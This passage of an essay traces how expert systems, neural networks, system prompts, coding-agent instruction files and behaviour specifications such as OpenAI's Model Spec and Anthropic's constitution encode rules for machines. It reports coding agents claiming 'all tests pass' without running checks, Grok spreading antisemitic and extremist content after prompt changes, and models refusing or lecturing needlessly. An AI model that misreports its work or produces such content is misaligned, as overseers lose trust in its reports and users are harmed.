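If the Dreyfuses were right, programs built from interviews with experts would be disappointing, because experts who have to give rules fall back on the ones beginners learn, and a program that follows those rules will be competent at best. The Dreyfuses did not regard R1 as a counterexample, because people also configured computers by working through combinations rather than by intuition.

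MYCIN is harder to explain for those who think expert knowledge cannot be written down, because outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's own experts. But a doctor had already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and typed them in, so the comparison tested only what MYCIN did with those findings, not whether it could have done the doctor's part.

### What laser builders could not learn from papers

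Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied how scientists pass on their skills. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written information alone. Every successful group had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

Some of what passed between them could easily have gone into a paper, for example how short a particular wire had to be. The scientists left it out because they didn't realise it mattered, or didn't know that others lacked it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated this from two other kinds of unwritten knowledge:

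- Relational knowledge can be stated, but people haven't stated it, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that others need it.
- Somatic knowledge depends on the body and brain. Most cyclists can't say how they stay upright.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling in traffic means knowing what other road users expect, which varies from country to country and changes over time.

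The example of cycling came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who had written about tacit knowledge in the 1950s. He worked out that a cyclist who begins to fall has to steer into a curve, and that for a given angle of lean the curvature should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature. Nobody learns to ride by reading this rule, because people can't do the calculation in time, although a machine can. Collins concluded that somatic knowledge limits what people can do with rules but need not limit machines.

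Collins's distinctions show that each explanation of brittleness holds for some of the knowledge. R1's experts could state an exception once a wrong diagram reminded them of it, so that knowledge was relational, and the builders had simply not written enough of it down. Collins thought collective knowledge was the serious obstacle for machines. People acquire it by living among others, and he saw no way to build a machine that could do the same.

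### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the knowledge engineers who interviewed the experts. She began fieldwork in American expert-system laboratories in 1986, joining in the engineers' daily work while observing it, and published some of her findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993).

She found that knowledge engineers talked about knowledge as a substance already in the expert's head that only needed extracting. They complained that getting it out was slow, and they often blamed the experts for being difficult or inarticulate. They generally interviewed experts instead of watching them work. They tended to rely on a single expert, so a program could present one person's opinion as the knowledge of the whole field.

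Forsythe traced this attitude to the engineers' training and to what they were building. They needed something to put into a program, so they came to think of knowledge as the explicit, general statements that could go into one. They tended to leave out anything that depended on a particular workplace or on what colleagues silently expected of each other. Few of them had any training in interviewing, and they did not think it required much.

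The engineers described their own jobs in a similar way. They told Forsythe about writing programs and solving problems, but left out the meetings, messages, teaching and fund-raising that filled much of their day. If they described their own work so incompletely, there was little reason to expect a complete account from a doctor in an interview.

Her fieldwork doesn't show how much better the programs would have been if the engineers had watched experts at work. It does weaken the argument, which the Dreyfuses' supporters might make, that poor results from interviews show experts can't state what they know. The engineers' interviewing method was often poor, which could also explain the results. Compton and Jansen, the inventors of ripple-down rules, took a more practical approach and asked experts only to justify correcting the program's conclusion about a particular case.

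### Rules for applying rules

Some philosophers have also argued that no set of rules could be enough, whoever writes it. Suppose a mail room tells its clerks to pack fragile parcels in padded boxes. The clerks then have to decide which parcels are fragile. A second rule might list glass as fragile, but they would still have to decide whether a fibreglass panel counts as glass, and a third rule would raise another question. If every rule needed another rule for its application, nobody could ever apply one. Immanuel Kant made this point in 1781, and Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed versions of it in the twentieth century. People do follow rules, so at some stage they must rely on something other than rules. Hubert Dreyfus thought this was skill, which he believed computers lacked.

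The usual reply is that a mechanism can end the regress. A rule interpreter needs no further rule for comparing a rule's conditions with working memory, because the computer's circuits are built to make such comparisons.

Lewis Carroll had made fun of the same mistake in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. The tortoise then demands a fourth premise, and so on. Achilles can never win by adding premises, because someone still has to draw the conclusion from them.

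Eurisko came close to a real case of rules for applying rules. It had heuristics for choosing which rule interpreter to use. If time was short, for instance, they chose one that checked early whether a rule could run in the time available. Eurisko did not need an endless series of interpreters, each chosen by another, because the LISP system and the computer underneath it ran the program.

This answers the regress, but it guarantees only that a program will apply its rules somehow, not that it will apply them sensibly. The mail-room program recognises glass only when somebody has typed "glass", so a person still has to decide whether the fibreglass counts as glass.

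Collins made a similar point about pocket calculators in *Artificial Experts* (1990). Someone who is 5 feet 9 inches tall can multiply 69 by 2.54 and get a height of 175.26 centimetres. Most people would round this to 175, because they know that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre. The user therefore does part of the job that the calculator appears to do alone. A program that replaced the user would need a mechanism for classifying everyday cases roughly as people do, and nobody knew how to write one by hand.

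### Competence learned from examples

Neural networks provided such a mechanism for many tasks. A network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program measures the network's error E on some examples and changes each parameter w to w − η(∂E/∂w). The derivative ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each change should make the error slightly smaller. After many repetitions, the network can often classify new examples correctly, although nobody has specified how to do it.

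At McCarthy's 1984 lecture, an audience member asked whether a program might need 20 years of experience to acquire common sense. He replied that by 1958 researchers had already written programs that learned from experience, but that those programs could learn only by adjusting numbers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was one of them, and no setting of its numbers could produce some kinds of good play, because it could not represent the situations that called for them. McCarthy was right about those programs, but later networks, which also learned by adjusting numbers, had millions or billions of them in arrangements that could represent far more.

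An early success was in recognising photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a trained network in a competition to name the main object in a picture, with five guesses allowed. It was wrong on 15.3% of pictures, while the next best entry was wrong on 26.2%. The team wrote no rules about what a dog or a bicycle looks like.

Chess tests the Dreyfuses' theory more directly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without anything resembling his intuition. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that people had largely designed. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. Much of its strength lay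 in judging positions from experience, which is close to what the Dreyfuses said experts do.

Language models provide the best comparison with Cyc. Levesque had proposed a test made of sentences like the one about the horse and the barn, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a review by Vid Kocijan, Marcus and others, reported that by 2019 language models with some further training on such problems were right more than 90% of the time. Kocijan and his colleagues did not accept this as proof that the models had common sense. But Cyc's staff had used sentences like these to decide what they needed to write, and the models could now handle most of them although nobody had entered the fact that barns have no heads. Lenat was right that authors seldom state such facts, but the facts influence which words people put together,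 and a program can learn much of what it needs from those patterns.

These results support part of each explanation. Programs became less narrow as they acquired more knowledge, as Lenat and McCarthy had expected. But people did not have to write that knowledge down as separate statements, the method Cyc was based on. The Dreyfuses were right that skill can come from examples without explicit rules, and in 1988 they called neural networks more promising than written rules. But they doubted that a network without a human body and human needs could generalise as people do, and the success of language models is evidence against the stronger versions of that doubt.

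A trained network's knowledge can be written down in the sense that somebody could print out its finite list of numbers and the instructions for doing arithmetic with them, so one could argue that the network is also a set of rules. But no expert could have dictated the numbers, and nobody can check them one by one as a doctor could check MYCIN's rules. The network's knowledge resembles a version of Polanyi's formula for cycling with billions of terms, because the machine can use it but people who have the same skill can neither state it nor follow it.

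Collins's doubts about collective knowledge are harder to settle. A language model doesn't live in a society, but it learns from what the members of one have written to each other. Collins had shown that a person can learn a great deal through language alone. After years of conversation with physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered technical questions well enough that specialists could not reliably tell his answers from a physicist's, although he had never done the physics. He still argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that a machine would have to take part in society to understand language fully. Nobody has established how much of that participation a large enough collection of text can replace.

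Learning from data did not end brittleness either. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Later models have no trouble with this question, so it is weak evidence about them. Lenat and Marcus's more durable argument for written knowledge was that Cyc could list every step behind a conclusion and the source of each fact it used. Lenat had an interest in saying so, having spent much of his life on Cyc, but the difference is real. When Cyc reached a wrong conclusion, its staff could look for the faulty assertion and correct it. A neural network has no such assertion to edit, so its developers have to train it further or tell it in words what to do differently.

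## Written instructions given to language models at run time

People who want to change a language model's behaviour through written instructions usually edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. A shop might instruct its customer-service assistant to answer in the customer's language and never to promise a refund. Programmers write similar instructions for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and change code. They usually keep them in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. These texts look like rule bases, and people revise them for similar reasons, but a language model carries them out very differently from a rule interpreter.

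### How the text acts on the model

The software around the model places the instructions in front of the conversation, and the model takes in everything together as one text, called its context. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one and adds it to the context, and the model calculates again. If s stands for the system prompt, u for the user's message and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, then

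P(answer | s, u) = P(x₁ | s, u) × P(x₂ | s, u, x₁) × P(x₃ | s, u, x₁, x₂) × …

A language model conditions on the system prompt when it generates each word of its answer, so any sentence in the prompt can influence every word, even if that sentence is unrelated to the user's question.

Ordinary code still decides which text gets into the context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collects its instruction files in order from the outermost folder to the one in which the user launched it. It loads a subfolder's file only when it works on something there, and by default it ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md. A rule may therefore have no effect because the model never received it.

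### Matching, conflicts and traces

A system prompt might contain the mail-room rules: put fragile parcels in padded boxes, put those over 10 kg in wooden crates, and send crates by freight. If a user asks about a 12 kg glass vase, the language model will probably recommend a crate and freight, because it learned in training how instructions usually affect the text that follows them. Unlike a rule interpreter, it has no separate step that decides which instructions apply.

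A language model has no fixed method of conflict resolution, such as preferring the more specific rule. When two sentences in a prompt conflict, the outcome depends on their wording, their position and the model's training, and it may change from one run to the next. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, but this is a learned tendency, and it doesn't settle conflicts within the same prompt. An author can add a sentence saying which instruction takes priority, but the model may fail to follow that sentence too.

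MYCIN could display the rule that led it to ask a question. A language model keeps no such record, because no step in its arithmetic corresponds to applying a particular sentence of the prompt. If a user asks it to explain a choice, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may be correct but isn't a record of how the choice was made. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some coding agents wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check.

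Language models handle gaps in their instructions much better than hand-written rule systems do. The original mail-room program could find no carrier for a parcel of books, but a language model would almost certainly suggest packing them in an ordinary box and posting them. It could also judge whether a fibreglass panel is fragile without anyone having typed "glass". An author can put the reason for a rule next to it. MYCIN had nowhere to record that its rule against giving tetracycline to children was there because the drug stains their teeth. A language model that is given this reason can take it into account when a child's infection may be fatal.

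Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, describes a project whose AGENTS.md file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. A production-rule system would have needed a rule about what to do with slow tests, but here a statement of fact was apparently enough. The comparison covered only a handful of tasks, and Khatri treated it as exploratory.

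Models sometimes follow an instruction that has lost its purpose. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also reports an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence reduced the problem. Models can therefore interpret a rule by its purpose, but they don't do so reliably, and an author can't tell from the text when they will.

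### How many instructions a model can follow

Language models can overlook instructions, whereas a rule interpreter never overlooks a rule, however long the rule base is. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. In their test, IFScale, a model had to write a business report that included every word on a list, in its exact form, and each word counted as one instruction. The lists grew from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10. The researchers tested 20 models on five lists of each length, and a program checked the reports.

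When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest fell quickly to between 7% and 15%. Most mistakes were omissions. On lists of about 150 to 200 words, the models missed noticeably more words from the last third than from the first, but on very long lists their mistakes were spread more evenly.

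The test partly measured how much a model would write. When asked to include 500 listed words, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

These figures are out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that three of the original models did about as well as before, while new ones included all 500 words. Arize had to extend the list to thousands of words to find the new models' limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a list of 5,000. Arize has a commercial interest in the subject and has not published a full methodology, but the improvement is too large to be a quirk of its method.

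Including a word is an easy instruction, though, and two other tests used harder ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set such things as the length, the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models up to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or making each sentence longer than the last. Both tests counted an answer as a success only if it followed every rule.

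| Test | Rules | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arize | Include an exact word | Share of rules followed | GPT-5.5: 99% of 5,000 |
| Eliav | Mostly words to include or avoid | Answers that follow every rule | Claude Sonnet 5: 94% with 10 rules, 24% with 40, none with 80 |
| Vasileva | Mixed, many about structure | Answers that follow every rule | GPT-5.5: below 50% with 7 rules |

GPT-5.5's limit was about 5,000 instructions in one test and fewer than seven in the other. A figure for how many instructions a model can follow therefore means little without the kind of instruction and the scoring method. An answer that breaks one of 80 rules follows 98.75% of them but fails under the stricter scoring method. If a model followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all 80 only 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰). At 95% per rule, it would do so less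 than 2% of the time.

Models also followed each rule less often as more rules were added. Averaged over Vasileva's 15 models, the chance of following a given rule out of k was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1), which is 72% for a single rule and 41% for each of eight. The models followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers. If each rule had independently had a 41% chance of being followed, that figure would have been below 0.1%, so the chance must have varied widely, presumably between strong and weak models and between easy and hard rules.

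Vasileva found that failures on different rules were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067. This suggests that most failures come from the number of instructions rather than from interference between particular pairs. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, used a set of 24 instructions and reached a different conclusion. In one of their examples, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format that could not accommodate a required heading or closing summary line. The model broke four of its eight instructions without warning.

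The two studies differ mainly in which combinations of instructions they included. Vasileva's program discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, while Anand and Chattaraj kept them because real prompts contain them. Among the 216 pairs whose instructions could both be satisfied, Anand and Chattaraj judged that about 12% interfered. That estimate is uncertain, since their own margin of error ran from 4.6% to 11.6%. Even so, most pairs did not interfere in either study. The few that do resemble the clash between the full-cabinet and heavy-disk rules, and an author can fix them once someone notices them. Failures caused by the number of instructions alone have no counterpart in a rule interpreter, and the only remedies are fewer instructions or a better model.

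Anand and Chattaraj also had a model rewrite each list, grouping related instructions and adding notes on which should take priority. With eight to 20 instructions, this added 11 percentage points to the share that GPT-5-mini followed and about 3 to the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed. It made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because stronger models already work out sensible priorities.

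### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers build up instruction files much as McDermott built up R1. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, which found that they grew through frequent small additions. In a survey cited by *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct a mistake by the AI, most often by adding a prohibition. The same paper cites research that found bloated files and contradictory instructions.

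Several groups have tested whether the files are worth having. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. They ran four coding agents on each task with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

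The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2%, which chance could also explain. The generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 23%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%. The agents ran more tests and read more files when they had instructions. Many of the instruction files included a project overview, but this did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

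Khatri's test was smaller but used newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. When an agent nearly succeeded, Khatri traced the failure to design or programming errors, not to missing information that the file could have supplied.

The evidence on running time and output is less consistent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the files cut the median running time by 28.64% and the median output by 16.58%. Khatri found no difference in either for Codex. The effect probably depends on what a file contains, since a warning about slow tests reduces running time and an instruction to run every test increases it.

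Instructions can be useful even if they don't help an agent solve more tasks, because a team may want it to use particular tools. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

Agents follow some kinds of instruction much better than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions with the changes that agents actually submitted. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. This split may be partly an artefact if many instructions applied to only one or two changes, because an instruction checked once can only be followed every time or never. Still, it suggests that a developer who sees an agent obey a few rules has learned little about whether it obeys the others.

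How well a coding agent follows its instruction file may depend less on the file's length than on the length of the job. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to compliance, but compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session. A rule interpreter, by contrast, applies a rule just as reliably late in a run as at the start.

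### Changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. A sentence in a system prompt is part of the context for every reply, whereas a production rule about South Africa would not have fired during a conversation about cooking.

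xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that whoever made the change had got round the company's review process, and that xAI would add further checks and round-the-clock monitoring. Around the same time, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

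In a second incident in July, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that the code was live for 16 hours and made Grok draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones. xAI removed the code and reorganised the system.

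The company also blamed three passages in the instructions, in a statement posted from Grok's account and reproduced by Willison (2025). One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". The company said it had found these passages through ablations, which means removing part of the text and seeing how the output changes.

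The dates, the offensive posts and the removal of the code are well established. The role of each passage is less certain, because the statement included no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without it. The instructions to match a post's tone and to be engaging may have caused trouble only in combination. In that case, removing either one would have stopped it, and a tester who removed one at a time would have concluded that both were at fault, even though each might have been harmless alone. Their effect also depended on the posts in the context, which the software update had changed.

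According to the statement, the passages did harm because they led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user. This explanation may be right, but it is an interpretation of Grok's replies, and no trace of the model's reasoning confirmed it.

### Testing a prompt after every edit

Outsiders can read a published prompt, but few would have thought an instruction to reply like a human was dangerous. Since reading a sentence can't show what it will do, developers run a fixed set of cases after every edit, a practice known as regression testing. These cases serve the same purpose as the cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules. Each consists of a message and a way of checking the reply. Developers run the old and new prompts on every case, preferably several times, because the replies vary.

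Suppose the old prompt passes 180 of 200 cases and the new one passes 184. The new prompt may have fixed 14 cases and broken ten. The developers should look at those ten individually, since one may involve a promise of a refund. They also shouldn't make much of the overall gain, because a split of 14 to ten could easily arise by chance. Khatri calculated that reliably detecting a change of ten percentage points in a coding agent's success rate would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Many prompt edits must have smaller effects, which would take more tasks to detect.

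Checks on whether a model followed its instructions can be wrong too. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviewed an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. Another language model judging the answers passed 65.7% of them, but a program that checked the same requirements passed only 21.3%. Developers often have to use a model as the judge, because no program can decide whether a reply is polite.

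A fixed test set also covers only the wordings and situations that somebody put into it. Dong and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, counted a task as solved only if a model handled several close variants of it. This lowered scores by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% even for GPT-5, the most robust model they tried. In another study that Kutomanov reviewed, models had to keep to a set of requirements through 50 turns of conversation, and their accuracy fell by more than 38%. A test set of single messages would miss that decline, just as a set of polite posts would have missed Grok's behaviour in extremist threads.

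If developers keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same cases, it may work on little else. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites research in which programs for automatically improving agents' instructions often fitted them too closely to the test tasks and did no better than simple methods on new tasks. Developers can guard against this by also testing the prompt on cases they didn't use to adjust it. They also have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, because the same prompt change can affect models differently. In Eliav's experiment with 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash.

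Developers can enforce some requirements with a conventional program instead of relying on the model to comply. If every change to the code must pass the tests, for example, the program can run them and reject any change that fails. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a tool called ContextCov that converts rules from AGENTS.md into such checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. The method works only for rules that a program can test, such as which package manager to use, so a rule that the code should be easy to read has to stay in the prompt.

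## Written behaviour specifications used to train language models

A system prompt adjusts a model that its developer has already trained. The developer also works from a written behaviour specification, which sets out how the model should act in general. The developer doesn't have to include this text in every conversation, because training changes the model's parameters so that it tends to behave as described. Two of the best-known specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec, which dates from 2024, and the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026.

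### From a document to behaviour

OpenAI wants its models to assume that users have good intentions. In the company's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer provides the plan, while a bad one starts by raising ethical questions about the business. This written guidance affects a model only once developers use it in training. They can use it to produce example answers for the model to learn from, to grade the model's own answers, or to teach the model the text directly.

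Anthropic's researchers combined the first two methods in Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022. A model answered a request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. With the tobacco request, it might have removed a lecture from its first draft. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model compare pairs of answers against the principles, and used its choices as a reward in further training, which made the preferred kind of answer more likely. The early principles were quite general. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service.

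In 2024, OpenAI's researchers described rule-based rewards, a more detailed way to grade answers. They broke a specification into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains profanity", and added rules for ranking answers by which statements were true. In simplified form, let φᵢ be 1 if statement i is true of an answer and 0 if false. The rules add w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … to the answer's reward, where each w is a weight. This is an objective function, like those for lettering maps, so an answer can score well on every statement and still be bad in a way that nobody listed.

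Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model the text of the safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Zhang and colleagues noted that this improved results on tests with manipulative requests and reduced unnecessary refusals.

With all of these methods, a new sentence in a behaviour specification takes effect only after more training, and the result depends on what the model generalises from the examples or grades. When McDermott added a rule to R1, by contrast, the program applied it exactly as written from the next order.

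OpenAI and Anthropic have described their current methods only in outline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques, and that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution. OpenAI keeps training recipes out of the Spec because they may change when the intended behaviour does not. When it revised the Spec in October 2026, it was exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. In that respect its approach still resembles the 2022 method.

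### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

The central part of the Model Spec is the chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order of authority since September 2025, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, which developers and users can't override.
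3. Developer: instructions from whoever has built an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it, along with defaults, such as truthfulness, that only an explicit instruction can change.
5. Guideline: weaker defaults, such as tone, which the model can drop if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers. OpenAI wants few absolute rules and many defaults, so that people can adapt the model to their needs within safe limits. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but a hard safety rule outranks a request for help making a bomb.

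The chain of command resolves conflicts between instructions mainly by who gave them. Recency matters only within a level, where a later instruction replaces an earlier one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi discussed the case of a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first. If they ask for the cake "even though I told you not to", it should place the order. The blogger thought that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly.

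Ranking the sources doesn't settle a conflict between two of OpenAI's own rules at the same level. OpenAI tries to anticipate some of these conflicts in the text. For instance, it wants the model to be warm but not to lie, so it specifies that the model should be polite without telling white lies. Like the combined rule for a heavy disk and a full cabinet, this resolves a conflict that somebody first had to notice. For less predictable conflicts, OpenAI lists factors to weigh. For example, an agent that might cause side effects should prefer reversible actions and keep them in proportion to the task, but it also has to finish the job efficiently.

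OpenAI gave several reasons for writing detailed guidance, even though a capable model might work out good behaviour from a short list of goals. People outside the company can use the text to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and object to the policy if it is intended. Employees can refer to it when they disagree. Models also usually know little about a user's situation, and specific guidance makes their answers to similar requests more consistent. OpenAI's most important argument was that intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. A more capable model may be better at predicting the effects of an answer, but people can still disagree about which effects matter more.

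Some rules existed only because earlier models were less capable. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learned to do this through training. In August 2026 OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering. A rule base can therefore shrink as the program that uses it improves. R1's builders could not expect this, because their interpreter was fixed.

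### Five revisions in fourteen months

OpenAI has kept revising the Spec, for reasons similar to those DEC's engineers had for revising their rules. OpenAI's release notes, and later ones copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), record five updates between September 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | New order of authority; rules for agents that act in the world |
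| October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a section on users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most detailed style guidance removed |

New products prompted the rules for agents, much as new VAX models had required new rules in R1. The sections on mania and teenagers cover particular users and situations that the earlier text had treated less fully. OpenAI also named ambiguous wording, public feedback and changes in its safety policies as regular reasons for updates. Most of these revisions changed what the company wanted its models to do, so they would have been necessary however it had trained them.

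The October 2026 revision was the largest reorganisation of the five. The new values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules because the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences. OpenAI kept a firmer default of objectivity. A user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't infer that the user wants one.

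OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. But the company added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. He also complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers, so they would not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This criticism is serious if it is right, because OpenAI's own advice on writing the Spec was to choose examples close to a difficult boundary.

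### Anthropic's preference for explained judgement

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain any rules it does want Claude to follow. It hopes Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to find the best action where those rules would fail.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for generally favouring judgement over rules. The first is that Claude is highly capable, so it should be able to use judgement as an experienced professional does, without a rigid checklist. The second is that Anthropic believes training a model to follow even a narrow rule can change its broader character. Its example was a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional subjects. If a model learns to do this even when it doesn't help the person, it may also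 learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself before looking after the user. It might then behave defensively in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

A developer can trace how production rules interfere with each other, but training a model on a narrow rule changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Anthropic presented this concern as its current understanding, not as the result of an experiment on this particular rule, so it is a good reason for caution but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

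Explanations are meant to limit such misunderstandings. If the model learns why professional help is often useful, it is more likely to recognise when it isn't. Anthropic therefore includes reasons, which MYCIN's rules left out, in its training material. But the model may still learn some other pattern that fits the same examples instead of the written reason.

Anthropic still uses a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, but only for especially high-stakes behaviour. One forbids meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and transparent, and easier to test. It objected to using more hard constraints because a model may apply a rule badly in a situation nobody anticipated, or follow it too rigidly.

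Anthropic and OpenAI take different approaches, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany pointed out that the constitution has many concrete elements, including definitions, examples, ranked priorities, and strong and weak duties. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules can't cover everything that matters, and its October revision asks models to understand what people intend instead of following instructions literally. CNA said this change echoed Anthropic's approach. thezvi thought the gap had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI's text still consists of principles for action while Anthropic emphasises character. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenAI now explains more of its reasoning but has also removed sections on curiosity and love of humanity.

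### A stress test with 410,000 scenarios

ONCOCIN's checker could list every combination of the conditions in a set of rules. Nobody can do this for a document in ordinary English, so Zhang and colleagues looked for contradictions and gaps by generating difficult requests and seeing where models disagreed.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write a request for each pair that forced a choice between them. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user about to meet a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing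 will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

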